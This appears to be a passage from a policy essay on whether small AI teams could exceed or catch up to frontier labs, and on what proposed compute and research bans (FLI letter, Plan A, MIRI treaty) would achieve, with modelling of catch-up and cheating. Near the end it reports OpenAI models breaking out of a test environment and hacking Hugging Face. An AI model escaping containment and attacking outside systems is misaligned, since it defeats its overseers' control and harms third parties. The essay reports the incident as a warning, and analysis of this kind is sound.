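The evidence on scale-dependence comes from a period in which the leading companies kept buying more chips. In an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether that affected the kinds of methods researchers found. They start from an extreme model of the problem:

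*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the available methods and *T* is training compute. If a team has a *T* of 10 and an *A* of 5, its capability is 50. Better methods can raise *A* to 10 and capability to 100. After that, better methods add nothing until the team gets more compute, so a team with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop progressing, however good its ideas were.

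Cunningham and his co-authors say Gundlach's group showed conclusively that past progress has favoured large runs. But they suggest this may be because companies expected their next run to be larger, and so looked for methods that would suit it. If compute stayed scarce for a long time, researchers might instead look for ways to get more out of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Economists call this directed technical change, in which inventors look for ways to use less of whatever is scarce.

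Some evidence supports the idea. The paper reports that the time to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. This matches the rate at frontier scale, although part of the saving may come from faster chips. The NanoGPT contest gave people a reason to improve small runs, and they improved them greatly. TRM also did unusually well for its size on grid puzzles.

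However, the contestants were trying to reach a level that OpenAI had reached in 2019, and TRM can only fill in grids. No small run has produced a model that exceeds the general ability of all earlier, larger models. Methods that mainly helped small runs would benefit small teams more than the leaders, so they could narrow the gap, which DeepSeek's methods haven't done. Nobody knows whether many such methods are left to find.

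### Research agents for hire

An AI research agent is a language model with access to a computer. It can write code, start a training run, read the results and choose what to try next without a person approving every step. A small team can rent agents from the leading companies and get far more hours of work than its own staff could supply.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tested how well agents could speed up NanoGPT training, the task that produced Muon. After interviewing contributors, Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues estimated that people spent about $2,500 of labour on each 1% of extra speed. The agents' costs included the language model and the chips for their experiments.

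*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that agents found improvements cheaply at first but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Returns on human work fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, so another might look different. On this evidence, an agent can quickly find the easier improvements that a small team has missed, but people are still better at finding the harder ones.

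Other tests show a similar divide. According to the companies' own reports, AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solved few of the complex debugging problems. Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. This suggests agents are getting better at judgement as well as coding, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

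Open-ended research is harder to score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2025 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, in which people rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with ideas from human researchers. But Trehan and Chopra studied four autonomous research attempts in 2026 and found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

Agents would change the answer more fundamentally if they could keep speeding up AI progress without extra people or chips. Cunningham and his co-authors call this self-sustaining acceleration and estimate that it would require each additional ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 comes to about 9% a point. Cunningham and his co-authors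 consider even that figure very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, though it appears to be getting stronger.

### Chips for the agents and control over access

A small team that rents agents still has to supply the chips for their experiments. With a thousand H100s, 125 agents could work at once if each used eight chips, as in the NanoGPT contest. But one test at a hundredth of GPT-5's size would take all thousand chips for 19 days, regardless of the number of agents. Running the agents also takes compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

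Agents relieve a shortage of labour, but Cottier's study of GPT-3 found that compute was the main obstacle. It is still uncertain how far extra labour can replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure this was inconclusive. Leading labs can also run more copies of the best models on their own research. Ho considers the gains from this perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expects them to grow within a few years. That could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

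The companies a small team would be trying to overtake also decide which models it can rent. Anthropic sells the public Fable 5 instead of Mythos 5, using the same base model with added safeguards. According to The Decoder, some questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says this affects fewer than 5% of sessions, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw it in about 8% of its tasks. A team using agents to produce training data might trigger the distillation filter more often.

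Governments can also delay access. OpenAI got clearance from the US government to release GPT-5.6, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*.

Open-weight models give small teams an alternative that a supplier can't withdraw once they have downloaded it. Epoch AI lists Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as free of restrictions on use. Its predecessor, GLM-5, has 744 billion parameters, which take up about 370 gigabytes at four bits each, so a model of that size would fit on a machine with eight H100s. A team would have to give up some of its chips to run agents on such a model, and the agents would be months behind those working inside the leading companies.

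## What a ban on exceeding the frontier achieves under each answer

A small team that runs downloaded models on its own chips doesn't need a leading company's permission. A government that wanted to hold AI at its present level would therefore have to decide whether to police such teams too. Several groups have proposed limits to stop or slow AI, but how well these would work depends on what small teams can do without a leading company's help.

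### Three proposals and where they draw the line

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The request came close to a pure ban on exceeding the frontier, because other companies could have gone on building models up to GPT-4's level. The letter gave no test for "more powerful", and no leading company announced a pause in response.

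In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more detailed proposal, *AI 2040*. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The group calls this Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan's aims are to slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

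Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes how the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. Companies then keep training stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan also bans very rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research, and requires total transparency about research.

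MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter regime. The United States and China would lead a treaty, joined by other countries, that would limit training compute and the size of chip clusters.

| Activity | Limit | Rule | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training run | Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed | A week on 16 H100s at full speed |
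| New training run | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Developer reports code and data, uses only approved methods, and needs consent from American and Chinese inspectors | – |
| New training run | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited | A month on 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited | About half of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and data generation for R1-Zero and R1 |
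| Chips in one place or linked together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Owner keeps them in a declared, monitored facility | About $500,000 of hardware in 2025 |

Article VIII adds restrictions on research. A technical body under the two countries would run the system and could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

### Why MIRI's limit is below existing models

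The 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit is below the compute used to train the leading open-weight models, so it bans much replication as well as attempts to exceed the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A company that repeated either run would break the rule without building anything more capable than existing models.

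The limit would also prohibit a fully open project such as Ai2's Olmo 3. Its 32B model was far from the frontier, but training it took an estimated 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, twice the limit. Most small reproductions of reasoning training would remain legal. The s1 fine-tuning run, for example, used about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of the amount that triggers monitoring.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They limit compute instead, because inspectors can measure it in advance. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, so they chose a level they considered safe with the methods of mid-2025 and left a margin for better ones. They also point to earlier treaties that set limits below what countries already had, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922,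 which required the major powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

This margin matters for small teams. If the line were at today's frontier, every improvement in efficiency would let someone exceed the frontier with a legal amount of compute. A lower line gives the authorities some time to notice.

Existing laws regulate large models without capping their ability, and they differ in how they treat modified models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million in compute. Later amendments brought the act, which takes effect in January 2027, closer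 to California's SB 53, which applies above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and counts a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A team that spends a few hundred dollars on distillation is far below all these thresholds.

### If small teams can only follow

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, one of which leads the other in AI. The follower's progress each month has two parts:

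follower's progress = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion, the know-how that the follower gets from the leader. The constant *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan calibrates the model so that the follower starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader halted. This gives a *δ* of 10.6% a month, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

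A six-month lag takes twelve months to close because diffusion weakens as the gap narrows. Before the halt, the follower keeps pace with the leader mainly by learning from it. Afterwards there is less left to learn each month, and the follower has to cover the last stretch largely through its own research. In a simplified version, where own research proceeds at a constant speed,

months to catch up = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

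Here *u* is diffusion divided by the follower's own research when the leader halts. If a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch up, *u* is about 3.9 and *δ* is about 0.133, and ln(4.9) / 0.133 is about 12 months. The full model gives slightly different figures because the follower's research speeds up over time.

Gan's 81% diffusion share follows from the six and twelve months, which are judgements by the AI Futures Project. If the twelve months stay the same but the starting lag is four months, the simplified version puts diffusion at 94% of progress, and with a lag of eight months it gives 58%. Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The model also describes rival states, whose companies have far more chips and staff than a group of a few dozen people.

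A follower that can only copy is the limit case, with own research set to zero. The gap then shrinks by the same proportion every month:

share of the gap remaining after *t* months = e<sup>−0.106*t*</sup>

About 53% of the gap remains after six months, 28% after a year and 8% after two. The follower keeps getting closer to the frozen frontier but never passes it. Students that learn only from a teacher's answers have a similar limit.

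Even a small amount of original research changes the conclusion. In the simplified version, a follower whose own research is ten times slower than in Gan's example still catches up, in about 28 months instead of 12. If its research is a hundred times slower, it catches up in about 45 months. It can then continue past the frontier, although very slowly. These times are probably too short for a small team, because the formula lets a follower approach the leader's level through diffusion whether or not it has the chips to train such a model. EleutherAI lacked those chips when it tried to match GPT-3.

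If small teams can't get past the frontier, the authorities can concentrate on the few companies that could. They would need to stop those companies' largest training runs and check that none continued in secret. Small teams would still spread existing abilities, but the authorities would not need to inspect them to keep the frontier where it is.

How quickly followers reached the frontier would then depend on what the leaders made available. Governments could restrict the release of weights, access to the best models and the publication of training recipes. In Gan's full model, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it by 1.5 months. The two cuts differ in size, so this doesn't show that limiting diffusion is the more efficient policy. Even with the diffusion rate halved, the follower catches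 up with the leader in about 15 months.

A halt by one country would still fail in Gan's model, because the rival does some research of its own and would eventually catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Gan's argument suggests it could take longer, since the company would no longer have an advancing leader to learn from.

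Gan also finds that the leader does not have to stop completely to keep its lead. In the calibrated example, it can stay ahead by spending a little under 1% of its compute on capability research, because the follower's own research is slow. A leader can therefore keep its lead under a capability ceiling that rises gradually, as in Plan A.

### If small teams can lead

If a small team could build a more capable model without a leader to copy, stopping the large companies would not stop it. The ban would also have to cover small clusters of chips, and probably research.

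Finding large data centres is fairly easy. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A small team at the upper limit has a tenth of that. To find groups of this size, governments would need mandatory reporting, sales records, whistleblowers, and interviews with technicians who build data centres. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to complete 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

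A group could try to get around this by training one model across many small clusters that are each legal. The draft agreement counts chips as one cluster if they are linked to work together, but inspectors would have to discover the link. *The Closing Window*, by MIRI's Peter Barnett, considers having governments limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size limit further, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic patterns. Lowering the limit would bring more ordinary users of AI hardware under inspection, and a capable adversary might disguise its traffic.

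MIRI says Article VIII covers research on distributed training, more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. It also covers training methods that would significantly increase general capability or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". The technical body could monitor or prohibit such work. Research on narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. MIRI cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment someone produces it.

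Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons to do it here. First, better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability every year, by a factor of three on the older estimate they use. Second, a single invention can bring a sudden jump. They credit the Transformer with a 7.2-fold saving, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and think the next such invention might come with little warning. Third, someone might find an approach other than deep learning that needs far fewer chips, and limits on large training runs would not cover it.

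Counting chips would miss much of this work, since about half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 catalogue needed no more than eight H100s. The experiments behind rotary embeddings used about a hundredth of the compute that triggers monitoring. A team could repeat them many times on an unregistered machine, so the authorities would have to track researchers and what they were working on.

### Objections to restricting research

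One objection is that the limits would damage safety work. In a discussion thread on the AI Futures Project's scenario, a commenter proposed making it a crime to spread advanced AI knowledge to people without a security clearance. One of the scenario's authors replied that such limits would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and developers' arguments that their systems are safe. The commenter answered that people still unconvinced of the danger have already ignored plenty of evidence, and that any delay to AI research is valuable in itself.

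That answer will persuade only people who already think almost all AI progress is harmful. The MIRI draft's reply is more practical. It allows special permission for safety evaluations and aims to keep the restricted area as narrow as possible. But safety work includes more than evaluations. Direct preference optimisation, for example, made models better at following instructions and was cheaper than the method it replaced, so regulators could reasonably classify it as either safety or capabilities work.

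That example also shows how vague the rules are. MIRI gives no number for a "dramatic" reduction in compute. Muon roughly halved the compute needed in Moonshot's tests, and the article doesn't make clear whether that would be enough. Scher and colleagues also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining so that it doesn't cover spellcheckers.

Their main remedy is a list of approved techniques. A developer running more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could use only methods on the list, so inspectors would not have to decide whether each new idea was dangerous. The technical body would update the list, and its director could change the boundaries of restricted research for up to thirty days in an emergency. This would make the rules much clearer for larger runs, but a researcher with eight chips would still have to guess which research was restricted.

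Verification is the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. They propose interviews, whistleblower programmes and inspections of training code, where an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research. *The Closing Window* adds that a government would struggle to recruit many leading researchers into a secret project unnoticed.

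The small number of experts is less reassuring if small teams can lead. Muon came out of a public contest and Johan Land works independently, so those who might find the next efficient method could include many people who have never worked for a leading company. *The Closing Window* also warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may keep inspectors out of classified programmes even when they have nothing to hide. AI research agents would make a ban harder to enforce, because interviewing people reveals little about work that software does by itself.

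Secrecy could also undermine an agreement between rivals. Another participant in the discussion of Plan A pointed out that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient method and could use it in secret. The commenter who had proposed the clearances agreed that this would still be very dangerous, but preferred it to everyone being able to use the method. Plan A instead publishes research, which makes cheating easier to spot but gives the same knowledge to every small team.

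### If small teams lead in methods but not in capability

The record of small teams so far best fits this intermediate answer. Under a ban, they would not pass the frontier themselves, but their methods would reduce the compute others would need to pass it.

A fixed compute limit therefore becomes more permissive each year. To hold capability constant, the authorities would have to lower the limit each year by the same factor as the compute needed to reach that capability. At 3× a year, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> after one year and 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> after two. The table applies the range of estimates for catch-up progress to the MIRI thresholds to show how soon a smaller run could match what 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP achieves when the agreement starts.

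| Yearly saving | 16 H100s for a year (2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP) | One H100 for nine and a half months (10<sup>22</sup> FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 0.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 20× | 0.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 60× | 0.4 years | 1.1 years |

Even at the slowest rate, a legal, unregistered cluster would match the banned scale within about a year and a half. The authorities could then lower the size limit for unregistered clusters, but they would soon be inspecting individual machines. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous models if methods kept improving. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and would not want anyone to.

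These times probably overstate the danger under a successful ban, because the rates come from a period when the leaders kept releasing better models. If the companies stopped looking for better methods, small teams might improve methods much more slowly on their own, but nobody has measured how fast.

However, the cap would give researchers more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, and that kind of progress would weaken the cap fastest.

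*The Closing Window* ranks continued algorithmic progress among developments that are almost impossible to reverse. Governments can confiscate chips or move them to a monitored site, but they can't take back a method once people know it. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Other advocates of a slowdown focus more on hardware. One participant in the Plan A thread suggested leaving methods unrestricted and sharply limiting the supply of compute, and estimated that this would often gain 15 to 30 years. If the compute needed for a given ability fell 3× a year, it would fall about 14 million-fold in 15 years. The estimate therefore depends on methods improving much more slowly when chips are scarce, which the commenter expects.

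Plan A would slow the improvement of methods while continuing to add chips. A participant in the same thread observed that the plan largely discounts the chance that a small laboratory will find a new approach that needs little compute. The participant agreed with this because about 90% of progress in methods, in their view, depends on scale, but called it an important crux. Evidence for such a high percentage is weak, because the XLab study's similar claim rested largely on the Transformer. Astral Codex Ten, which supports the plan, accepts that a deal between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once university-scale hardware can train a dangerous model, because anyone could then be hiding a few suitable computers.

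### Whether catch-up continues after the leaders stop

The value of a ban on exceeding the frontier depends on whether followers progress through diffusion from the leader or through their own research. Once the leader halts, diffusion runs out as the gap closes, but followers' own research continues and gets faster as they acquire more chips.

Gan shows how this affects an agreement in which both countries halt. Neither model improves during the pause, so the capability gap stays the same, but both countries keep building data centres. In the example, compute doubles every six months and a fourfold increase in compute doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. If the follower breaks the agreement later, it therefore needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. It would need 12 months if it broke the agreement at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year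 and 5.74 months after two.

The leader has to discover the violation and restart its work within that time. Gan calculates how the time would shrink if the follower relied less on diffusion and more on its own research but still started six months behind.

| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after 24 months | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
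|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 5.74 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 3.55 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 2.60 months | 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 months | 1.71 months | Never |

The last column comes from a game in which each country decides whether to cheat. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and successful cheating 3.2. A country caught in time gets the race payoff of 1.0. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* on average, which equals 2.5 when *p* is about 32%. To deter cheating, monitoring therefore has to catch about one attempt in three before it succeeds.

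As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to achieve that 32%. In the example, the agreement holds only while a violation by the follower would take at least 6.89 months to succeed, because deterring a faster one would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. The catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while compute that doubled every three months instead of six would end it in month 10.9. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. But the catch-up time shrinks in the model whenever the follower does some research of its own and its compute keeps growing.

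This creates a problem for Plan A, which continues to expand computing capacity. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports that Tom Davidson calls this extra compute "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, companies could quickly redirect the chips to the research it had restricted. The post suggests a version of the plan that limits capability mainly by limiting compute, which would also be easier to enforce. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing.

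The MIRI draft measures its 16-chip limit in H100-equivalents, so buying faster chips doesn't give a team more legal computing power. A team that stays within the limit can get ahead only through better methods, which is why Article VIII is so important. New chips above the limit go to monitored facilities, where a government could still redirect them if it left the agreement.

Both proposals would work somewhat differently if catch-up stopped by itself. The authorities could then leave small clusters and most research alone, and the main danger would be cheating by a leader or a rival state. If small teams instead kept improving methods without the leaders, a ban on exceeding the frontier would need increasingly intrusive controls just to stay as effective as it was at the start.

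### Dangerous abilities below the frontier

A ban on exceeding the frontier does nothing about dangerous abilities that models already have. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, an incident that 80,000 Hours cites as a warning about loss of control. A ban that started afterwards would have left those models in use and allowed others to build equally capable ones.

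According to *The Closing Window*, a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models, about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary storage drive. Developers also save many copies during training, and nobody has found a reliable way to prove to a rival country that all of them have been deleted. Once a sufficiently dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, and inspect even small clusters that could run it.

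Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to come into force before that point. They judged existing models safe enough in 2025, so the agreement lets people keep using them. They counted 50 to 100 models already trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Developers had released the weights of many of these models, so the draft limits large modifications instead of trying to prevent their use.

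Followers could also still reach abilities that only the leading companies have now. At the rates discussed earlier, a team with sixteen chips might match GPT-5's general ability between 2027 and 2030 without exceeding any frontier. A model well below the frontier in general ability could still be dangerous in one field, such as hacking or biology. A limit on general capability would not cover it, and neither would a limit on training runs if the model needed little compute.
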